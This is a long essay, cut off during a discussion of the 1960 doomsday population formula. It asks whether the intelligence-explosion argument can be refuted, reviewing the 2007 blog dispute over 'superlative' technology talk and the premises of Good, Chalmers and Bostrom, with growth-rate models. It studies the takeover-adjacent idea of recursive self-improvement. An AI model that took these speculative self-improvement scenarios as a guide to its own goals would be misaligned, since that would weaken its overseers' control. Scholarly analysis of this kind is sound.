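# Can the intelligence-explosion argument be refuted, and how large could the effects of nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technology be without it?

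## Background: the argument, the four technologies and the 2007 dispute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid run of machine self-improvement that takes machines far beyond human intelligence. The argument is that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better designer than itself, which could build a better one again. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

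Writers on the subject often run three terms together:

- *Recursive self-improvement* is a mechanism. An AI system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains.
- An *intelligence explosion* is a process which that mechanism might drive, in which the gains come fast enough and go far enough to leave human intelligence well behind.
- The *singularity* is the break in human history that an intelligence explosion is said to cause.

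A machine can keep improving itself without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose its first redesign of itself adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and every later redesign adds nine-tenths as much as the one before. The machine improves forever but never gains more than 100 points in total. If every redesign instead adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, the total gain passes 980 points by the twenty-fifth round and has no ceiling. Only this second machine could explode, and even then only if its rounds do not take longer and longer. Some economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for a stricter case, in which capability grows without limit in a finite time. The rounds would then have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite number of years.

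The term "singularity" is used even more loosely. Vinge listed four routes to it, only one of which was a computer built to be intelligent. The others were large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential, but recalled that John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history, apparently meaning only that ordinary technology was speeding up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. Michael Anissimov, one of the idea's own defenders, remarked in the comments under Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* that critiques of the singularity are "all-over-the-map"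 because the term has so many meanings, and that even some people who embrace it cannot say exactly what they mean.

Still, Vinge's version was a forecast, and he described how events could contradict it. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, or machine minds might be impossible for some deeper reason. If so, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

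### The four technologies

NBIC stands for nanotechnology (the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of mind and brain). The label comes from *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce commissioned in 2002. The report treats the four fields as strengthening one another.

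The technology blogger Brian Wang gave an example of such strengthening in the comments under Soft Machines' *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*. Faster computers make better models of molecules possible, and these models help people who build things out of proteins and DNA. If the fields behave this way, adding up separate estimates of each field's effects will give too small a total. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about computing, and whose forecasts for the other three fields depend on it, will be too optimistic about all four.

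An intelligence explosion would be one extreme event within this group of technologies. A case for large effects from NBIC does not depend on it, or on molecular manufacturing, the best-known extreme proposal in nanotechnology. Molecular manufacturing is Eric Drexler's idea of machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In the 2000s, people who believed in one of these proposals tended to believe in the other, which is part of why the arguments about them became so hard to separate.

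### Transhumanists and singularitarians

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In a follow-up post, Jones quoted the blogger Roko, who described the hope as a world that has solved "old, hard problems like death, ignorance and unhappiness". In the 1990s the most visible transhumanists were the Extropians, who were strongly libertarian. By the 2000s the label covered a looser group, including campaigners for radical life extension, enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing, and singularitarians.

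Singularitarians cared most about superhuman AI and wanted to influence how it arrived. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Anissimov, its media director by 2010 (Weird Things, *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, 2010), explained in 2007 that the institute worked towards "Friendly seed AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that is capable in all fields instead of just one. "Seed" means that the machine starts small and improves itself, and "friendly" means that its goals include the good of humanity as a whole.

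These people did not all agree. An anonymous graduate student, whom the other commenters called "Utilitarian", took the risk from AI seriously and argued at length in the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico, 2007). But he called it ridiculous that the AI developer Ben Goertzel thought five million dollars would be enough to bring about the singularity. In his reply to Roko, Jones listed three bold predictions. Anissimov expected full molecular manufacturing between 2015 and 2025, but that period has passed and nobody has built the technology. Kurzweil expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, though Roko remembered his date as being in the 2040s. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thought that within 25 years medicine could triple the life expectancy of a fifty-year-old.

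### The dispute of autumn 2007

Dale Carrico taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a blog called Amor Mundi. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published his essays and those of the people he attacked. Richard Jones was a physicist who had written a book on the direction he thought nanotechnology should take, and he ran the blog Soft Machines.

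On 28 September Carrico replied to Nick Tarleton, a young newcomer to transhumanism who had asked whether small groups might build world-changing technologies on their own. The reply, *Still More on Superlativity* (Carrico 2007), contains his clearest definition of "superlative". He used the word for talk that credits technology with "a kind of autonomy" and "a kind of sublime significance", and not simply for talk of "big changes", which few people would deny that technology brings. He thought such talk tends to borrow religious imagery, to serve religious needs such as the need for a deeper meaning, and to stir up the passions of true believers. He also thought it often goes with a disdain for the body and for other people's ways of living.

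Carrico himself said it follows from this definition that superlative outcomes "are not achievable at all", because they aim at transcendence. His claim is about what a certain kind of talk aims at, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular machine will work.

*A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) criticises three ideas and matches each to an attribute of God. Superintelligence, a machine mind far beyond ours, corresponds to omniscience; superlongevity, an indefinitely long life, to omnipotence; and superabundance, the end of scarcity through advanced manufacturing, to omnibenevolence. A longer essay, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), widens superlongevity to "supercapacitation", which covers human enhancement generally, and names the practical work from which Carrico thought each dream distracts. In his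 view, superintelligence draws attention away from network security and usable software, supercapacitation from medical research and access to healthcare, and superabundance from the administration of public welfare.

In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico (2007) gave two reasons for paying attention to such a small movement. He thought its language suited powerful interests and so influenced public debate more than its size would suggest. He also thought an extreme case shows the assumptions of mainstream technology talk in a purer form.

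Jones joined the dispute in October, after the *Daily Telegraph* ran a story about a forthcoming BBC series by the physicist Michio Kaku. In *We will have the power of the gods*, on Soft Machines, he applied Carrico's phrase "superlative technology discourse" to discussions that start from a real emerging technology, skip the near future and go straight to the most radical projection of it. He complained partly that transhumanists' judgement was biased, because they had built an identity around the outcomes they were forecasting. When Wang pressed him for an objective definition, Jones said that a superlative vision has to imply "a radical discontinuity" with the current situation. This test depends on the size and kind of the predicted change rather than, as Carrico's did, on the meaning that people attach to it.

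The replies came quickly. Anissimov answered Jones at length on his own blog and urged transhumanists to give up any attachment to a particular outcome. Roko accused both critics of wanting to ban imagination. Wang filled Jones's comment threads with lists of technologies and asked whether each one counted as superlative. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published "In Defense of Superlativity" by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, and Carrico (2007) responded with "Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense". The exchange was still going in 2009, when Carrico (2009), in *achievement of superlative futurology*, quoted Anissimov as saying of superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance that he would "openly embrace these goals".

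### Two questions left standing

Tarleton repeatedly asked whether there was an objection to the prediction itself. He wrote that the technical questions about superintelligence remained, whatever the psychology of the people who proposed it. Carrico agreed that he had not taken them up. On 29 October he told Anissimov that he did not claim certainty that nothing like the singularitarians' scenarios could happen, and that his critique had "never taken that form". Earlier that month he had said in passing that two proposed routes to AI were close to zero in probability, but he did not argue for it. His critique of transhumanists therefore left open whether machines would improve themselves past human control.

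In 2007 it was easy to postpone that question. "Utilitarian" asked Carrico's side which developments in AI would justify serious work on timelines and safety, and suggested several, including software that could solve major open problems in mathematics with proofs humans could understand. James Fehlinger, a regular commenter who sided with Carrico, replied that those would be "pretty interesting developments". By December 2026 AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so people can now look for the feedback loop in measurements instead of only imagining it.

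The other question is what someone who expected very large effects, but nothing superlative, would forecast. Anne Corwin, whom Kaku's programme had interviewed, wrote that most sensible people see utopia and apocalypse as "equally unrealistic propositions". The 2007 debaters hardly explored the enormous range between the two. When Roko challenged Jones to describe the world of 2080, Jones described a stable population of perhaps 8 billion, all healthy and decently off, living on decentralised renewable energy, mostly solar. Roko protested that this gave people nothing to look forward to, because the developed world already lived that way.

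I think Roko misjudges the size of the change Jones described. By Wang's rough count in the same dispute, about 1 billion of the world's 6.5 billion people then lived in developed countries. Jones's scenario would therefore bring decent living standards to something like 7 billion more people. That would be among the largest changes in human history, even without a new kind of mind or an end to scarcity. But Jones explicitly offered the scenario as a picture of how things ought to be. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to specify the mechanism, the size of the effect, the timescale, the obstacles and the evidence that would show the forecast to be wrong.

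## Criticising a prediction and criticising the people who make it

Tarleton was asking for a substantive critique, an objection that bears on whether a prediction is true or well supported, regardless of who makes the prediction or why. "Computer chips will reach a physical limit too early" is a substantive critique of the intelligence explosion, and so is "this forecast extends a curve far beyond the data". "You only believe this because you are afraid of dying" isn't one, even if it is true of the believer.

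A substantive critique may still be wrong, since the chips may have plenty of room left to improve. An objection can also matter a great deal without being substantive. A forecast that panics voters into accepting bad laws does damage, but an accurate forecast of an epidemic could do the same.

Much of the support for a forecast about an unfamiliar technology is somebody's word, so whether the forecast is "well supported" depends partly on that person's honesty and competence. Yet "whoever makes it" seems to rule such facts out. Whether they matter depends on what each piece of support rests on. If a singularitarian publishes a measurement that anyone can repeat, his motives have no bearing on it. His motives do affect how much his opinion is worth if he says that, after ten years of thought, he expects superhuman AI by 2030, but they don't affect the rest of the case.

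### Harm in the present

Carrico thought the debate about feasibility was part of the problem. In his exchange with Tarleton, he argued that superlative talk has its real effects now, through its images, metaphors and assumptions, whether or not the machines are ever built. In his view, hype feeds pointless consumption, frightening talk about risk helps militarists, and superlative talk as a whole encourages the view that ordinary people have nothing useful to say about decisions that affect them. He thought demands for technical debate draw attention away from these effects and towards an imagined future. He compared singularitarians' calculations to monks' debates about how many angels fit on a pinhead, which an outsider can judge without joining the monastery, however clever the monks may be.

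Two years later Carrico charged more specifically that loose talk about artificial intelligence had inspired bad software that irritated people by pretending to think for them. Carrico also claimed that talk of Drexler's nanotechnology had made it nearly impossible to discuss the regulation and funding of real nanoscale research. A historian could check these claims about cause and effect. But even if they were all correct, and a government wasted its whole nanotechnology budget because of Drexler, his machines might still be possible.

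The five-point summary of the critique that IEET published has the same gap. Only its first charge, that superlative talk is "hyperbolically unrealistic", is about whether any prediction is true. The other four are about psychology and politics.

Tarleton granted that sounding religious is usually a bad sign, but said this is only a rule of thumb. A technology does not become unattainable or unlikely because some people treat it religiously. How likely a small group is to be able to build a decisive technology, and how urgent the matter is, are largely technical questions. He also noted that Carrico seemed to have decided the matter was "not very urgent" without examining the question.

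That last point weakens part of Carrico's case. Worrying about something that will probably happen in twenty years is preparation, so Carrico can't call superintelligence a distraction without some estimate of its probability. His complaints about elitism and authoritarian longings don't depend on such an estimate, and Tarleton's reply doesn't refute them.

### Whether unconvinced experts are evidence

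James Fehlinger, siding with Carrico, replied to Tarleton that nobody had demonstrated the feasibility of AGI or molecular manufacturing to the satisfaction of "the intellectual world at large", and that believers dismissed or shouted down outsiders who brought serious technical arguments. He thought anyone who failed to see this had fallen for a guru or for his own hopes. Jones used a similar argument on Soft Machines. He quoted the physicist Don Eigler, who said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions wrong at best. Jones could explain transhumanists' attachment to them only as group-think combined with wishful thinking.

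Expert opinion is evidence when the experts know the relevant subject, have examined the claim, and have reached their views independently. Otherwise, citing it is a mere appeal to authority. Eigler's remark has some weight because he was reporting on people in neighbouring fields, though only those he happened to know.

Fehlinger's case on AI was weaker. When a reader asked him for the most serious technical critiques, he recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus first, then the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and the linguist George Lakoff. The critiques he had in mind attacked the idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules. In a passage that Fehlinger quoted, Dreyfus conceded that the failure of this programme did not prove it impossible. Fehlinger also found it less implausible that AI could be built by simulating biological nervous systems. Farrell and Shalizi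 point out in their 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology* that today's AI consists of messy statistical models trained on large amounts of data, not the orderly systems of symbols and rules that the pioneers expected to build. So the experts Fehlinger recommended had mostly criticised a method that AI developers later stopped relying on.

A claim that has failed to convince people has also not necessarily been refuted. "Utilitarian", the anonymous student, illustrated this with drug development. If 90% of new HIV drugs fail in trials, a buyer should pay at most 10% of what a guaranteed success would be worth, but the drug is still worth something. He thought people should discount AI in the same way, in proportion to the uncertainty. Fehlinger objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, were an established technical possibility by the time physicists began warning about them in 1939. "Utilitarian"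 replied that the human brain shows intelligence to be possible just as a chain reaction shows fission to be possible, but he admitted that far more engineering steps separate the brain from AI.

Experts can also change their minds. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the literature on existential risk from AI but acknowledge that well-known scientists now lend it considerable legitimacy. AI experts were among those who signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to believing in an intelligence explosion, but a critic who counted experts' disbelief against the singularitarians in 2007 must also give these signatures some weight.

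### The genetic fallacy, and when motives are evidence

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who dismisses a senator's reasons because she got her idea from a dream. The dream explains where the idea came from, but her reasons for it might be excellent. Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives a historical case. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When other countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the Nazis, although Nazi politics had no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

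According to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, philosophers have widely accepted since Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work that how people arrive at a belief is separate from what justifies it. But the separation isn't complete. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes an argument that uses the best explanation of why people hold a belief to infer whether it is likely to be true. For example, if a thousand sailors report a reef and the best explanation is that the reef exists, their reports are good evidence, but if they all copied it from one old chart, their reports add no evidence beyond the chart itself.

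Four sorts of fact about believers can matter in this way:

- *Reliance on testimony.* Few people can check a forecast that combines chip design, neuroscience and chemistry. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, adds that the experts often can't either. A physiologist who works with an electronics engineer has to take the engineer's statements on trust, and both badly want their contributions to combine well. One person's optimism can then spread through a whole NBIC forecast without anyone having checked it.
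- *Selection.* Suppose that 100 researchers look at the intelligence-explosion argument, 20 find it plausible, and only those 20 make it their speciality. A survey of specialists will then find near-unanimous belief, although four-fifths of the people who looked at the argument were unmoved.
- *Financial interest.* A company that needs investors has a reason to announce that superhuman AI is close, whether or not it is.
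- *A poor forecasting record.* Anissimov's missed dates for molecular manufacturing are a reason to give less weight to the next date he offers.

In an exchange with Brian Wang, Jones pointed to the poor record of six oil-price forecasts that authoritative bodies had published between 1997 and 2001. Their forecasts for 2007 clustered around $18 a barrel, but the actual price was several times higher, so their close agreement had been little evidence of accuracy. Wang answered that most forecasters are bad and that people should find the few who are consistently right, such as the commodities trader Jim Rogers. That is a fair reply, but it accepts Jones's principle that a forecaster's record counts.

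An example with invented figures shows how far such facts can move a probability. Publicly available evidence gives an intelligence explosion before 2040 a 10% chance. A respected forecaster then announces that it will happen. If she makes such announcements in 80% of the cases where they are true and 20% of the cases where they are false, her announcement is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it is not. This raises the chance to about 31%. Then a journalist discovers that she owns a large part of an AI company. If a person in her position would make the announcement in 95% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones, the chance drops to about 15%.

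But if she would have made the announcement whether or not an explosion was coming, the chance only returns to 10%. It can't go lower unless people like her are more likely to announce an explosion when none is coming. Discrediting her removes her testimony but leaves the other evidence unchanged. Facts about the world can lower the chance much further. If engineers found an obstacle that was twenty times as likely to exist if the prediction was false as if it was true, the 10% would fall to about half of one per cent.

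Arguments about motive also apply to the people who use them. When Jones worried about transhumanists' attachment to particular outcomes, Wang told him to drop his own attachment to "Soft Machines", the title of Jones's book and his name for a different kind of nanotechnology.

### When "if" becomes "when"

Some critics attack the forecasters' reasoning rather than their motives. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) examined discussions of the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement and found a recurring pattern that he calls the foreshortening of the conditional. A sentence begins with a possibility ("if this technology came about") and ends with a problem that needs attention now, as though the technology were no longer hypothetical.

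Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann thinks people slide from this to the claim that anyone who raises a biological doubt about whether the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

Suppose that an implant able to read thoughts has a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and that if it exists, it has a 90% chance of causing serious invasions of privacy. The chance that the implant causes such invasions is then 4.5%. A writer who forgets that the 90% depends on the implant existing discusses the invasions as though they had a 90% chance of happening.

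Nordmann identifies other forms of the same slide. One is to treat whatever the laws of nature allow (physical possibility) as something people can build (technical possibility). Another is to reverse the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility that it will exist by then. Nordmann took him to mean that whatever we can't rule out deserves serious attention, and compared this to the creationist's demand for absolute proof of evolution. Nordmann is right that ignorance does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom's conclusion that people should consider the possibility requires much less than equal odds.

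Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where, he says, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody started by working out an ethics for life under water. He accepts improbable scenarios as thought experiments, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, because philosophers can learn from them without believing them. But he objects when people present such scenarios as foresight and use up ethical concern, which he calls a scarce resource, while existing technologies go unexamined. His example is deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods at the flick of a switch.

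*Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), a reply in the same journal, objected that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. "Utilitarian" had made a practical version of this point to Fehlinger. Much of what reduced the danger of nuclear war, such as game theory, ways of securing weapons and the hotline between governments, could have been worked out before the bomb existed. People who wait until a technology is obviously close may not have time for the slow parts of the preparation. So a 4.5% chance of a large enough harm may well deserve attention, provided that people don't treat it as more likely than that.

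Nordmann's critique is substantive because it addresses how well supported a prediction is. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If someone predicts thought-reading implants by carelessly extending a graph, pointing out the carelessness returns the prediction to whatever probability it had without the graph.

Bareis and colleagues applied Nordmann's idea to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and growth models that assume acceleration. One paper simply stipulated that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The review is good evidence that weak reasoning gets into academic journals, but poorer evidence about the best version of the intelligence-explosion argument, because the reviewers left out books, blogs and commentaries, which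 they say dominate the debate.

### Sorting some real critiques

Critics seldom keep to one kind of objection. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) writes mainly about people. As the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, he treated the believers as a joke. By 2025 he found them frightening, because rich and politically connected men had joined them. He describes them as a cult whose members worship technology, want more of everything and are afraid to die. Even if all of this is true of Kurzweil or Sam Altman, it does not affect what a machine can do.

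One of these remarks is a factual claim, that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. It is substantive because an oncologist could dispute it with survival figures. It counts against Kurzweil's picture of technologies accelerating together, but it has little to do with Good's narrower argument, because machines could get better at designing machines even if cancer remained just as hard to treat.

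Horgan also quotes Altman's remark that climate change will not be particularly difficult to address "once we have a really powerful superintelligence". He answers that AI's data centres are making the climate worse. He could have used Nordmann's objection here, because Altman says "once" instead of "if" and so assumes that superintelligence will arrive.

Farrell and Shalizi open their essay with the origin of the idea. They write that debates about AI grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s, and that it is a scandal that this dream is still alive. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic commentary, notes that this history is incomplete, because versions of the idea go back to von Neumann and Good. A complete history would not help the objection, though. Farrell and Shalizi stress that the myth is at least twenty years older than large language models,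 the systems behind today's chatbots. Early believers therefore can't have based the idea on evidence about those models, but they also can't have adjusted it to fit them, and a forecast normally gets credit for coming before the event.

Their other objections don't depend on the idea's history. They argue that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also object to the hope that a general AI could run a government by finding the best policy. Their example is the US Work Projects Administration, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No calculation can settle such a choice until someone has decided how much each goal matters, and that decision is political. This is a good objection to one promised benefit of superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that such AI won't exist.

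The commentary in Compact uses the Marxist idea of fetishism to explain why the superhuman computer, the most extreme of Vinge's four routes, crowded out the others. In fetishism, people see their own collective work as an independent power that rules them. This may explain the route's popularity. If so, that popularity is poor evidence for the prediction, but the prediction could still come true.

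In *Singular Simplicity*, which appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann mixes all these kinds of criticism. He criticises believers when he writes of "wishful thinking", and their reasoning when he complains that they apply Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips, to biology and the study of the mind. He also denies outright that technological progress has been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change.

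This objection is substantive, though one family's experience is weak evidence for it. One reader began listing the changes since about 1957 to agree with Nordmann and persuaded himself of the opposite. His more serious criticism was that past acceleration would support the idea of a singularity but isn't necessary for it. Even if technology had slowed down for a century, a self-improving machine could still set off an intelligence explosion.

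Nordmann's best point in the article is about brain implants. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Some enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that the method depends on intense concentration, and that removing that need would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain. He names the missing knowledge, so a neuroscientist could show he was wrong by supplying it.

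### A neutral forecaster

We can test an objection by asking whether it would be just as strong if a neutral party had made the prediction. Suppose an actuary publishes the same forecast for the same reasons. She owns no shares in AI companies, has never read Vinge, and will receive the same fee whatever she concludes.

Horgan's charge of cultishness does not apply to the actuary, and neither does the charge of fetishism in Compact. Nordmann's point about thoughts and brain processes is as strong as before. His charge of foreshortening applies only if she has at some point treated a possibility as a fact, rather than giving it a 5% probability and keeping to that figure. Fehlinger's objection that experts are unconvinced still applies, since she would not convince them either, and its weight depends on what those experts have examined.

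In one sense, Carrico's objection keeps its force against the actuary's forecast, because newspapers could turn that into hype too, and politicians could use it to frighten people. But this is an objection to how people talk about the forecast, and it doesn't change the actuary's number. We therefore have to test whether an objection has force against the prediction itself.

It works equally well on critics. If Jones were replaced by a neutral physicist who had not written a book about a rival kind of nanotechnology, Wang's complaint about Jones's attachments would no longer apply. That would leave Jones's point, made in the same comment thread, that some advances, including AGI, need conceptual breakthroughs whose nature and timing nobody can predict.

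## The argument premise by premise, and what refuting it would take

An objection to the prediction itself has to deny some step in the reasoning behind it, so the steps need to be visible. I. J. Good's own statement is very short. In the passage that later writers usually quote, often with the date 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Written out, his argument has five steps:

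1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. Machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good used the word "unquestionably" for step 4 but gave only odds for step 1. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's sentence calling step 1 more probable than not within the twentieth century. Earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine. This counts against Good's judgement of step 1 but has no bearing on step 4, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

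Steps 1 to 3 don't establish step 4. The machine might design a successor only slightly better than itself, or take a century to do it. Good had noticed some of these gaps in a 1962 essay. He wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, as a company can be too large, though he preferred other explanations for the facts that suggested this. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. He used "explosive" to mean progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is much less than many later writers meant by an explosion.

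### Chalmers fills in the steps

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to make critics say which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
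2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or lack of interest.

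For premise 1, Chalmers argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence and that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in detail. Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because changing how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

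Premise 3 is Good's step 4. For each machine to go on designing a better one, each gain in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines pass 100 times their starting level at the 49th improvement. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, they never get more than about 21% above their starting level.

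Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The example also doesn't compare intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could reply that only design ability matters. But Turing's machines did not go on to design anything, so the example covers only one step of the repeated design that the argument needs.

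A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody in which a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one, because a pupil's brain can take in only a limited amount. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make step 4 unquestionable. Step 4 has to be supported by facts about machines, for example that an engineer can give a machine more memory.

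### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, replaced the proportionality thesis with a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence costs. Once the machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Suppose that the two rise in proportion. Then everything depends on recalcitrance:

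- If it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent finds each further unit half as costly, growth is hyperbolic and heads for infinity.
- If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and growth is only linear.

A critic therefore has to do more than show that improving a machine is hard, as a reader pointed out in the comments under *Don't Fear the Reaper*, an attempted refutation of Bostrom that relied on the difficulty of prediction. If recalcitrance is high but constant, growth is still exponential, only slower. The reader argued that recalcitrance would have to increase at least linearly with intelligence, over the range that matters, to stop the explosion.

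Bostrom had to show that recalcitrance falls. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of machines every 18 months, in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. Thorstad answers that effort in semiconductor research had to grow eighteenfold to keep Moore's Law going, and that doubling a chip's transistors does not make a machine twice as intelligent. On those figures recalcitrance rose, which removes Bostrom's historical support for hyperbolic growth, but machine researchers might still do better than the chip industry did.

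### How fast the growth has to be

Chalmers and Bostrom defend different claims. In Thorstad's formulation, which he takes from earlier authors, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and cause a break in human history. In Good's 1962 essay, the quantity is scientific progress, and the break comes when human scientists "take a back seat". Chalmers's quantity is intelligence, and his argument doesn't require a particular growth curve as long as AI++ arrives within decades of AI+. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, growth of just under 10% a year would reach it in fifty years. Bostrom thinks the whole increase will likely take between minutes and a few years.

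Under linear growth a quantity gains the same amount every year, and under exponential growth it gains the same percentage. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage keeps rising, so quickly that the quantity would become infinite on a definite date. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way this could happen. If machine researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then run twice as fast themselves. The next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

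| Growth | First doubling | Thousandfold rise | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding 2% of the starting level a year | 50 years | almost 50,000 years | never |
| Exponential, 2% a year | 35 years | almost 350 years | never |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| Hyperbolic, Bostrom's model | 7.5 months | 17.9 months | 18 months |

Bostrom's figures follow if outside designers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, the machine starts by contributing as much effort as they do, and its effort then grows with its intelligence while theirs stays constant. Under these assumptions, the second doubling takes 4.7 months and the third takes 2.7.

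Nobody has to believe in the infinite value. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids it, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a more practical reason to doubt it. Each round of self-improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next machine. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total.

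But growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite on a particular date. For example, a machine that gains 10% in its first month, 20% in its second, 30% in its third and so on would pass a thousand times its starting level in its fourteenth month, sooner than Bostrom's machine. Its level would never become infinite. So a critic who disproves that growth becomes infinite at 18 months has refuted the strict sense of "intelligence explosion" that some economists use, but not the ordinary sense.

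### The population formula of 1960

The most famous hyperbola of this kind described the growth of the world's population. In November 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a formula to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, over which the population had taken less and less time to double. On a curve like theirs, the population doubles roughly each time half the remaining time before doomsday passes. Counting from 1960, it would double by about 1993, again by about 2010 and again by about 2018, and become infinite on the date in the title.

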